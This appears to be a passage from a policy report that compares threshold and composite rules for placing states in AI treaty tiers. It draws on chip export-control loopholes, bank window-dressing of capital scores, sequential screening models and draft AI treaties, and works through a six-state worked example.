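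This works only if the drafters know roughly what changes cost and what membership is worth, those figures are similar for all parties, and the changes are cosmetic. If a party at 114 really reduces the dangerous activity to 99, it no longer belongs in the tier, and a threshold of 85 requires too large a reduction.

When costs follow no simple pattern, finding a rule close to the best possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is only locally optimal, or better than its near neighbours. These results matter less for a treaty with 200 parties and a few indicators, because negotiators could compare many candidate rules by computer. They would probably find it much harder to learn the parties' costs.

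Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam in a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the method's assumptions about how hard gaming would be were partly wrong. They also considered keeping the rule secret, which treaty parties could hardly accept, but noted that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results.

### The American chip rules

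In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) used an all-of test for the strictest controls, which covered chips with both high processing performance and fast connections to other chips. The government would normally refuse a licence for a chip that met the test. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the connection threshold as 600 gigabytes a second, adding both directions together, and the effective date as 21 October 2022.

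The performance measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation, and the threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992. Its connection speed was exactly 600. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400, and the H800, a similar variant of the newer H100. Both were outside the strictest class because they met only one of its two conditions.

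The same 2022 rule put an any-of test on a lower class of chips with lighter controls. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a chip fell into this class if it reached either 8 trillion operations a second or a connection speed of 150 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had taken the A800 out of the upper class by cutting the A100's connection speed by a third, but the A800 was still well above both lower thresholds. To get below them, Nvidia would have had to cut the connection speed by about another 60% and give up nearly all the processing performance, leaving a chip of little use for training AI.

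The slower connection mattered because large AI models train on many chips that constantly exchange data, but the government evidently considered the change too small. Export Compliance Daily quotes the Bureau as saying that some chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped connection speed from the test and kept the performance threshold. It also added a threshold for performance density, which is the performance figure divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* sets out the new test for the strictest class. A chip meets it with

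performance of at least 4,800, or (performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92)

The new rule took effect in November 2023. Dropping a condition from an all-of rule can only widen the tier, and here it brought in the A800 and H800, whose processing performance had always met the threshold.

An official told reporters that the density test was meant to stop companies from stringing smaller chips together to match a restricted one. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and so a density of about 6.0. A chip with half the area and half the performance would score only 2,496, but its density would still be about 6.0, so the second route would cover it. To lower the density without losing performance, a manufacturer has to use more silicon, which raises its costs.

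The Bureau corrected and clarified these rules in 2024, in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less processing performance than the H100 but faster memory. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of them. Chips had previously been able to avoid the strictest class by having a slow connection, because that class required both a fast connection and high processing performance. Under the new requirement, matching the H20's connection bandwidth was enough for a chip to need a licence. The government began granting licences for the H20 again that summer, so whether a chip can be exported depends on licensing policy as well as on the thresholds.

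### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

The Basel score for global banks is based mainly on figures from the last day of the financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by briefly reducing its business around that date, a practice called window-dressing. The change is almost entirely cosmetic, because the bank is just as important to the financial system a few weeks later.

*Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. It focuses mainly on the face value of privately traded derivatives, which has a weight of 6.67% in the score. The 70 banks held about 97% of the world total.

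Banks shrink at the end of the year for many reasons. To isolate the effect of the score, the researchers compared 15 banks that were usually up to 40 points below a bucket boundary with 55 that were above a boundary or far from one. Only the first group could expect a small cut to save them capital. The researchers then compared both groups before and after 2016, when regulators began to phase in the capital surcharges.

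Before 2016 both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards the 55 banks' cuts stayed about the same, while the 15 banks' cuts grew to more than 20% in 2019 and were still nearly 15% in 2020 and 2021. After allowing for size, capital, type of business and country, Naylor and colleagues estimated that the surcharges led banks just below a boundary to cut their derivatives by 8 percentage points more than the others. This extra reduction came to about €30 trillion a year, or 5% of the world total, and explained about half of the year-end fall.

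The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. As printed, the study's main formula adds the fall from the previous quarter to the recovery in the next one and divides by the average of those two quarters. A bank that went from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would score 20%, although it fell by only 10%. Two simpler measures in the study compare the end of the year with one earlier quarter and give an extra fall of 6 points. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), a later policy brief by the same researchers, puts the effect at 3% to 5% of the world total.

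The result also depends on what counts as "just below". The effect was clear under three of the study's five definitions, but not under the two that included banks 15 or 25 points above a boundary. That fits the explanation, since a bank already above a boundary may expect supervisors to move it back up if it briefly falls below. But the researchers chose their main definition after seeing the pattern in the same data, so the result is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the definition in advance.

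Some banks already face a higher capital requirement as important domestic banks, so a lower Basel score would not reduce the capital they must hold. These banks window-dressed less on average, which also supports this account.

The evidence on other indicators is weaker. Repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds, count towards several of them. The study found an extra year-end fall of 13 points in repos, but this was only marginally significant, and not significant among the larger banks alone. Naylor and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Bassi and others that used daily transactions. It found that three global banks close to a boundary cut the repos that would appear on their year-end balance sheets and three banks further away did not, but six banks are too few to rule out chance.

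The derivatives cuts alone would seldom lower a bank's score by much. In mid-2022 the 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, an average of 3.7% of the world total each. That share adds about 25 points to a bank's composite score, so a 20% cut removes about 5. A bank 30 points above a boundary would have to cut other business as well.

Some banks seem to have avoided a higher bucket. A 2023 study by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik compared EU banks' year-end scores with estimates for the neighbouring quarters. Naylor and colleagues report that, between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than they would have had if measured on the other dates, and that three of them avoided classification as global systemically important banks. According to an abstract republished by Mondo Visione, banks with stronger capital ratios window-dressed less. The comparison shows that the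 measurement date changed some classifications, but it cannot show why each bank shrank.

Because the scores are relative, banks that cannot easily shrink for a few weeks may lose out. Shrinking is harder for retail banks than for banks that trade in markets, so retail banks can look more important than they are.

### The banks' reply and the Basel Committee's response

The largest American banks dispute this evidence. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, published by their trade group, the Financial Services Forum, compares how scores changed between the third and fourth quarters of 2018 to 2023 at the Forum's eight members and at 29 other American banks, which were too small to face a surcharge and had no reason to manipulate their scores. In both groups, scores rose at some banks and fell at others, which the Forum took to mean there was no "smoking gun". It pointed to ordinary causes of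 year-end changes, such as tax planning and contract renewals. It also cited the cost of reporting figures daily.

The Forum is right that a fall in a bank's score does not prove intent. But its comparison groups all eight large banks regardless of their distance from a boundary, so it could easily miss an effect concentrated among those just below one. A rising score is also compatible with window-dressing, because the score might have risen further without it. Tax planning and contract renewals could explain why all banks shrink in December, but they do not easily explain why banks just below a boundary started to shrink more than the rest once the surcharges began.

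In February 2024 the Basel Committee decided to consult on window dressing by banks (Basel Committee, 2024). Finadium reports that the proposal would replace year-end values with averages over the year. The Committee considered averaging month-end, quarter-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. In November 2024 it discussed the comments it had received and said that its work would continue in 2025 (Basel Committee, 2024).

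How much a bank can lower its figure with a temporary cut depends heavily on the type of average used. A bank that cuts its derivatives by 20% for the last two weeks of the year lowers its year-end figure by 20%, an average of four quarter-end figures by 5%, and a daily average by about 0.8%. It could repeat the cut at every quarter-end, but it would lose business four times a year. To lower a daily average by 20%, the bank would actually have to do 20% less business over the year.

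### Tests taken in turn

The date of measurement also matters when a rule has several thresholds, because officials may check them at different times. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) compares applicants who must pass several tests at once with applicants who take the same tests one after another. Applicants who take the tests in sequence don't have to keep meeting the requirements of a test they have already passed.

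In one example, an applicant starts with 0 on two features, x and y. The first test requires 4y − 3x to be at least 1, and the second requires x to be at least 1. The effort a change takes is measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new values. To pass both tests together, the applicant must move to x = 1 and y = 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. To pass them in turn, the applicant can raise y to 0.25 and then x to 1, for a total distance of 1.25. The applicant would then fail the first test but does not have to take it again. With other pairs of tests, the saving in effort can be arbitrarily large.

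The saving arises because raising x helps with the second test but hurts with the first. Cohen and colleagues prove that if raising any feature never hurts on any test, an applicant who starts out failing every test gains nothing by taking them one at a time.

Applicants in the model want to pass, so it fits an all-of rule for a benefit. The equivalent for a burden is an any-of rule, since a party stays out only if it is within every limit. Suppose a treaty places a state in a tier if it has more than ten ammunition depots or keeps more than 1,000 tonnes in any one of them. A state with 12,000 tonnes cannot be within both limits on the same day, because ten depots of 1,000 tonnes hold only 10,000. But if inspectors count the depots in March and weigh their contents in September, the state could have ten depots in March and spread the ammunition evenly across twelve by September. It would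 avoid classification without destroying any ammunition. Checking both on the same visit prevents this, and so does a threshold for total tonnage.

The proof about tests that never conflict is limited for treaties because it assumes that each change costs a party the same however long it lasts. A bank that holds down its derivatives loses business for as long as it does so. Even if lowering one indicator never raises another, a party with costs like these saves money whenever officials check its indicators on separate dates, because it can let each one rise again after the check.

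As a defence, Cohen and colleagues also propose tightening every test by the most that an applicant could manipulate its result. No unqualified applicant then passes, whether the tests are given together or one after another, though some qualified applicants may fail. Under an any-of rule that imposes burdens, the same defence means lowering every threshold. This avoids misses but causes more false alarms, and it creates extra costs for parties that have to reduce their readings to stay out.

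## Which rule suits AI capability tiers for states

The combination rules in the earlier sections classify countries, companies, banks, weapons and chips. The main draft AI treaties set thresholds for AI models, training runs or clusters of chips, and give every state the same duties. Drafters would therefore first have to decide whether an AI treaty needs tiers of states at all and, if it does, borrow a rule from another field.

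### What the draft treaties classify

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention contains no threshold for the risks of general-purpose AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Eight of the jurisdictions in that study negotiated or signed the convention, and none took on duties aimed at such models by doing so. The numbers come from unofficial drafts.

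Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that states prohibit AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. States would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used. The prohibition is therefore an any-of rule with one test for compute and another for capability, but only the compute test has a numerical threshold. Miotti expects the compute limit to fall over time.

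Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that lets national AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and add other metrics. The institutes could correct a bad threshold without renegotiating the treaty, but governments would have to ratify the treaty without knowing which models it would cover.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, proposes limits close to Miotti's. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second.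 At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster could do little damage on its own.

| Draft | Thresholds | What they apply to | How the draft distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap (2023) | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP | AI systems | It does not |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | Left to safety institutes | AI models | It does not, but the United States and China must join |
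| MIRI's agreement (2025) | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP; 16 H100s | Training runs and chip clusters | The United States and China are the first council members |

Some drafts treat states differently, though not by measuring their capability. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow only parties to the treaty to own or run chips that could lead to superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation, and a state with no AI industry could obtain that certification.

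Proposals from 2026 follow the same pattern. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes one compute limit for all signatories. ICT4Peace (2026) would apply binding rules only to systems above a "compute-and-capability threshold", which most naturally means that a system must meet both tests. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed common limits for AI developers. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal would measure models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of text.

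*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) comes closest to the rules in earlier sections. It sorts AI systems into three tiers of public access by four criteria: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field of use, and purpose and safety record. A system goes into the highest tier that any of the four indicates. A harmless purpose can't lower a system's tier, so a program for schools would move up if it proved capable enough. This is an any-of rule with several levels, but it too classifies systems rather than states.

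Prohibitions need to apply equally to every state, because a state far too small for any top tier could still break the compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% efficiency, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, though they make up only about 1 in 2,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Tiers make more sense for duties that need not be universal, such as hosting permanent inspectors or paying for them.

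### Country tiers in American export rules

The clearest example of AI tiers for countries is a US export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the rule put countries into three tiers and also controlled exports of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Countries under an American arms embargo faced near-total restrictions, and a large middle group faced caps on the computing power it could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

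The American tiers were lists of countries, grouped by something closer to trust than capability. The top tier included close allies such as the United Kingdom, France and South Korea, the middle tier included the United Arab Emirates, and the bottom tier included China. A formula based on capability would hardly have produced this order. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes China as the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability.

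With a list, every government can see which tier it is in, and none can change its tier by adjusting a measurement. But a list doesn't define how a government can earn a different tier, and revising it takes a political decision whenever capabilities change. Washington could write a list without other governments' consent, although allies in the middle tier objected. A treaty would need those allies' consent, and they might accept a formula more readily than a list if they accepted its indicators.

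### Six states and three indicators

A trial on six states shows what such a formula would require. It uses three indicators, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

- **chips:** the state has at least 5% of the world's frontier AI chips;
- **training:** its developers have completed a run of at least 10²⁴ FLOP, the level that MIRI would ban;
- **models:** its best model is no more than 12 months behind the world's best on a common index.

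In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the research group Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips (5.5%) to China. Epoch AI traced another 15.7 million to the companies that own them. American companies would need to own only 13% of those to hold a tenth of the world total. The largest cloud companies are American, so the table lists the US share as above 10%.

Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI's 2025 report puts that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither model is recent, so these figures are minimums. Finke put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones in July 2026. "Missing" means the example has no source for that value.

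| Indicator | Threshold | United States | China | France | United Kingdom | South Korea | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips | 5% | Over 10% | 5.5% | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | At least 2 × 10²⁵ | At least 4 × 10²⁴ | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Months behind the best model | 12 | 0 | 7 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

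Suppose a state meets m thresholds and u of its readings are missing. A k-of-n rule puts the state in the tier if m ≥ k, leaves it out if m + u < k, and otherwise leaves the result open. For four of the six states, m is 0 and u is 3, so the result is open under every rule. However, chips held outside China and the traced companies total 3.36 million, and the threshold is 5% of the world total, or 1.01 million, so at most three states could reach it from that pool.

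The two composites need a common scale, so this example scores each indicator from 0 to 1, with its threshold at 0.5. A chip share of 10% or more scores 1. Training compute is scored on a logarithmic scale, from 0 at 10²² FLOP to 1 at 10²⁶. The model score falls from 1 for the best model to 0 for one 24 months behind. China scores 0.55 on chip share, 0.65 on training compute and 0.71 on the model indicator. The cut-off for both averages is 0.5.

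The United States and China meet all three thresholds, so they cannot show how the rules differ. Three invented states can:

- a host state with 8% of the world's chips on its territory, nearly all for foreign firms, a largest training run of 10²³ FLOP and a best model 20 months behind;
- a developer state with 1% of the chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on computers rented abroad and a model six months behind;
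- a user state with 2% of the chips, a run of 10²³ FLOP and a model of its own 22 months behind, which relies on openly released foreign models.

| State | Any-of | Two-of-three | All-of | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In | In | In | At least 0.94: in | At least 0.94: in |
| China | In | In | In | At least 0.64: in | At least 0.63: in |
| France | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
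| United Kingdom | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| South Korea | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| United Arab Emirates | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Host state | In | Out | Out | 0.41: out | 0.32: out |
| Developer state | In | In | Out | 0.53: in | 0.38: out |
| User state | Out | Out | Out | 0.18: out | 0.16: out |

A missing value can make the geometric mean much more uncertain than the arithmetic mean. If the developer state's chip share were unknown, its arithmetic mean could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.83, so the state would be in the tier regardless, but its geometric mean could range from 0 to 0.83.

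### Moving the thresholds

The next table lists every state whose class under a counting rule changes when the thresholds are changed one at a time, except the four states with no data.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chip share from 5% to 2% | The user state enters under any-of |
| Chip share from 5% to 10% | China leaves under all-of; the host state leaves under any-of |
| Training run from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP | The host state enters under two-of-three; the user state enters under any-of |
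| Training run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | China's result becomes open under all-of |
| Training run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | The US and Chinese results become open under all-of; the developer state leaves under two-of-three |
| Model delay from 12 to 6 months | China leaves under all-of |
| Model delay from 12 to 24 months | The host state enters under two-of-three; the user state enters under any-of |

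No single change would alter the classification of the United States or China under any-of or two-of-three, because each meets more thresholds than those rules require. Under all-of, China qualifies only narrowly. If its chip count were 12% too high, its true share would be just under 5%. Its share would also fall to 5% if the rest of the world added 2.2 million chips and China added none. A treaty could prevent growth elsewhere from changing a state's classification by setting the threshold as a number of chips, but would then have to raise that number as the world total grew.

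The composite rules are sensitive to the cut-off and the scale. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 brings in the host state under the arithmetic mean, and raising it to 0.6 removes the developer state. If a state needed 25% of the world's chips to score 1, instead of 10%, China would have an arithmetic mean of 0.53 and a geometric mean of 0.47 on its documented figures. Negotiators could therefore decide China's classification while appearing to discuss a technical detail.

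### Hosts, developers and users of open models

Whether the host state belongs in the tier depends partly on whether chips are counted by location or by ownership. It has 8% of the world's chips by location but might have only 1% by ownership, in which case it would meet no threshold. Ownership is easier to establish than location. Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's chips to named companies, but the facilities it identified house only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

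Location matters more for inspections, because the host government can admit inspectors to a data centre and cut off its power. But it may have no control over what foreign tenants do with their models. An any-of rule therefore correctly includes the host state if the tier mainly brings inspections. If the tier also restricts research, the rule imposes duties on a state whose own scientists are far from the frontier.

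The developer state has the opposite profile. The all-of rule and the geometric mean exclude it because it has few chips, much as California's SB 53 excludes a developer with little revenue from its upper tier. This exclusion looks like a mistake, since renting the chips does not make the resulting model any safer.

The treaty would also have to define a "domestic" training run. If a developer state rented its chips from a host state, and the treaty credited the run to the state where the chips are, the host state would meet the thresholds for chips and training, while the developer state would meet only the one for models. Under a two-of-three rule, the host state would then qualify instead of the developer state. The definition therefore matters as much as the rule when states use cloud computing. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would restrict access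 to cloud computing for states outside the agreement.

None of the five rules includes the user state, although its companies may run very capable systems. The Indian Express notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The treaty could count the best model that people in a state can run, whoever developed it. The user state would then be perhaps seven months behind, and an any-of rule would include it. But the rule would also include nearly every other state, because they can download the same model.

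A duty on the state where a developer releases such a model would do more good. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Tests of the original model therefore reveal little about the altered copies. No government can recall those copies, so the last good opportunity to test is before release.

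### National AI indices

Several organisations use composite scores to rank countries by AI strength. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers areas including research, the economy, education, policy and public opinion. Users can change the weights, which is useful for researchers but means the tool has no single score for a treaty to adopt.

Most of these indices also measure much more than the ability to build dangerous systems. Suppose computing power and models make up 30% of an index and other factors make up 70%. A state that scores 0.9 on computing power and models and 0.3 on the other factors gets 0.48, while a state that scores 0.3 and 0.7 gets 0.58. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the less capable state would be in the tier. If the index rewards good AI policy, a state could even be given extra duties because it had regulated well.

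*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) is more cautious and compares seven jurisdictions, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and South Korea, on separate measures. It divides computing capacity into three forms because each gives a different kind of access. It does not merge estimates of the AI workforce into one ranking, because sources define AI jobs differently. A treaty may be able to use data from national indices, but their total scores are a poor basis for assigning duties.

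An index of models is more promising, though only as one indicator. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, to detect whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its threshold is crossed when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not cross it. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress over the previous 134 days was 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the trend of 16.4. Measured only from the company's previous model, released 61 days earlier, progress was 3.3 times the trend.

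Anthropic and Epoch AI used different sets of benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. This is why Anterola and colleagues define a harmonised threshold as a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it. At the past trend, China's seven-month delay would equal about 9.5 points. If each state chose its own tests, differences between the tests could easily hide a gap of that size.

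### One high reading or two

Supporters of an any-of rule can point to the size of the possible harm. In the earlier example with three independent indicators, any-of was the best counting rule if a miss was at least 48 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss that led to a catastrophe killing millions of people would be far more than 48 times as bad.

The rule also works well with a strict approach to missing data. Toh and Jain would allow regulators to place a system provisionally in the next higher tier until its developer shows that its safeguards work. A treaty could likewise treat a missing reading as meeting the threshold, which would give governments a reason to publish their figures. In the six-state example, all four states without data are in the tier under each counting rule if missing readings count as met, and all four are out if they do not.

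But an any-of rule needs a usable test for each route to harm, and some of those tests do not exist. Anterola and colleagues found no evaluation of biological risk that is widely accepted, covers every stage from planning to attack and still distinguishes between the best models. The three indicators in the example are also not separate routes to harm, because a state needs both computing power and skilled developers to train a dangerous model. An any-of rule includes the host state even though it has only one of them.

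A two-of-three rule protects better against mistakes. China would remain in the tier even if the count of its chips were badly wrong. The rule protects less well against secrecy, because a government that hid its largest training run would probably hide the resulting model too. That would lower two of the three readings and leave only the chip count, which would be enough under any-of but not under two-of-three. Two-of-three is therefore better suited to a treaty whose parties make honest errors than to one whose parties conceal their work.

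### Consent and graded duties

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, which favours an all-of rule. Such a rule keeps the top tier narrow, so middle powers that might otherwise refuse to sign face lighter obligations. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification when choosing the conditions for relaxing an agreement's limits. He argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that takes away too much of its sovereignty.

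However, the states that a narrow tier leaves out could soon catch up if those in it stopped AI development. MIRI's 2025 report estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. An all-of tier containing only these two states could not hold back AI development for long. It is easier to defend as the first stage of an agreement that later adds other states.

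Composites are most attractive for duties that can vary by degree, because they then need no cut-off. If the United States, China and the three invented states shared a budget of $100 million in proportion to their arithmetic scores, the United States would pay about $35 million and the user state about $7 million. This fivefold difference is modest for a leading AI power and a state with no strong developer. It is this small because the scale caps chip shares and compresses differences in training compute.

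A different scale would change how much states contribute, and no scale is obviously fair. The annotated treaty on the book's website avoids this problem by basing contributions on the UN's existing scale, with a floor and a ceiling. Inspections do not need a composite either, because the number of inspectors can depend on the number of chips and sites.

### Nested rules and open models

Anterola and colleagues combine "and" with "or" conditions in their models of attacks. An attacker must complete every stage but can complete some stages by more than one route, so counting only one route would understate the danger.

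The same reasoning suggests a rule for states. Computing power and expertise are both necessary, but a state can obtain each in more than one way:

(owns chips or rents them) and (develops strong models or adapts open ones)

A rule that requires access to chips and either strong models of the state's own or access to open ones describes the danger better than two-of-three does, because a state with both kinds of model still needs chips. But as long as anyone can download a strong open model, every state meets the model requirement. The rule then reduces to access to chips, which is close to what the compute-based drafts already use.

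*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to make compute the main trigger. Capability tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The paper proposes using the tests only to adjust the compute threshold, for example when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed.

The California report on frontier AI policy argues against relying on compute alone, because it does not show how many people use a model or what effects the model has. This is compatible with using compute to trigger the duties that must begin before training, when there is nothing else to measure. Tests and user numbers can then trigger later duties.

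### A separate indicator for each duty

A treaty could also drop the tiers and attach each duty to the indicator that triggers it. The next table does this for the three invented states, using the thresholds from the example.

| Duty | Indicator | Host state | Developer state | User state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chip sites and admit inspectors | Chips on its territory | Yes | No | No |
| Report large training runs | Runs by its developers | No | Yes | No |
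| Test models before release | Quality of its best model | No | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents | None; applies to every party | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When each duty has its own threshold, states take on duties that fit what they do, and negotiators do not have to agree on weights or on how many thresholds a state must meet. A measurement error wrongly imposes or removes one duty, not all of them. A state that gets below one threshold also escapes only the duty attached to it, so it has less reason to try. MIRI's draft already works much like this. It requires chip monitoring for clusters above 16 H100s and training oversight for runs above 10²² FLOP, so a state with neither has few duties.

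The main drawback of replacing tiers with separate thresholds is the loss of a simple bargain. ICT4Peace argues that a binding regime on extreme risks will not attract broad support unless it also offers access to AI, such as shared regional computing power. A tier can combine burdens and benefits in one package for a government to present to its parliament. Separate duties can have their own rewards, as in Belfield's proposal to offer chips in return for certified regulation, but a long list of exchanges is harder to negotiate and explain. Separate thresholds also don't account for combinations, so a state just below all three would have no special duties, although it might be more worrying than a state just above one. Lower thresholds would reduce this problem but require more reporting.

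Separate duties also have an advantage in timing. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A state could therefore rise from well below a threshold to well above it between annual reviews and keep its old tier until the next review. The annotated treaty draft instead requires a party to report any run above 10²² FLOP before the run starts. The treaty's agency then has 30 days to respond or ask for more time, and if it does neither, the run is approved. Seats on the treaty's council can change more slowly, so a list is enough to allocate them. The draft reserves five of the 15 seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and fills the other ten by election.
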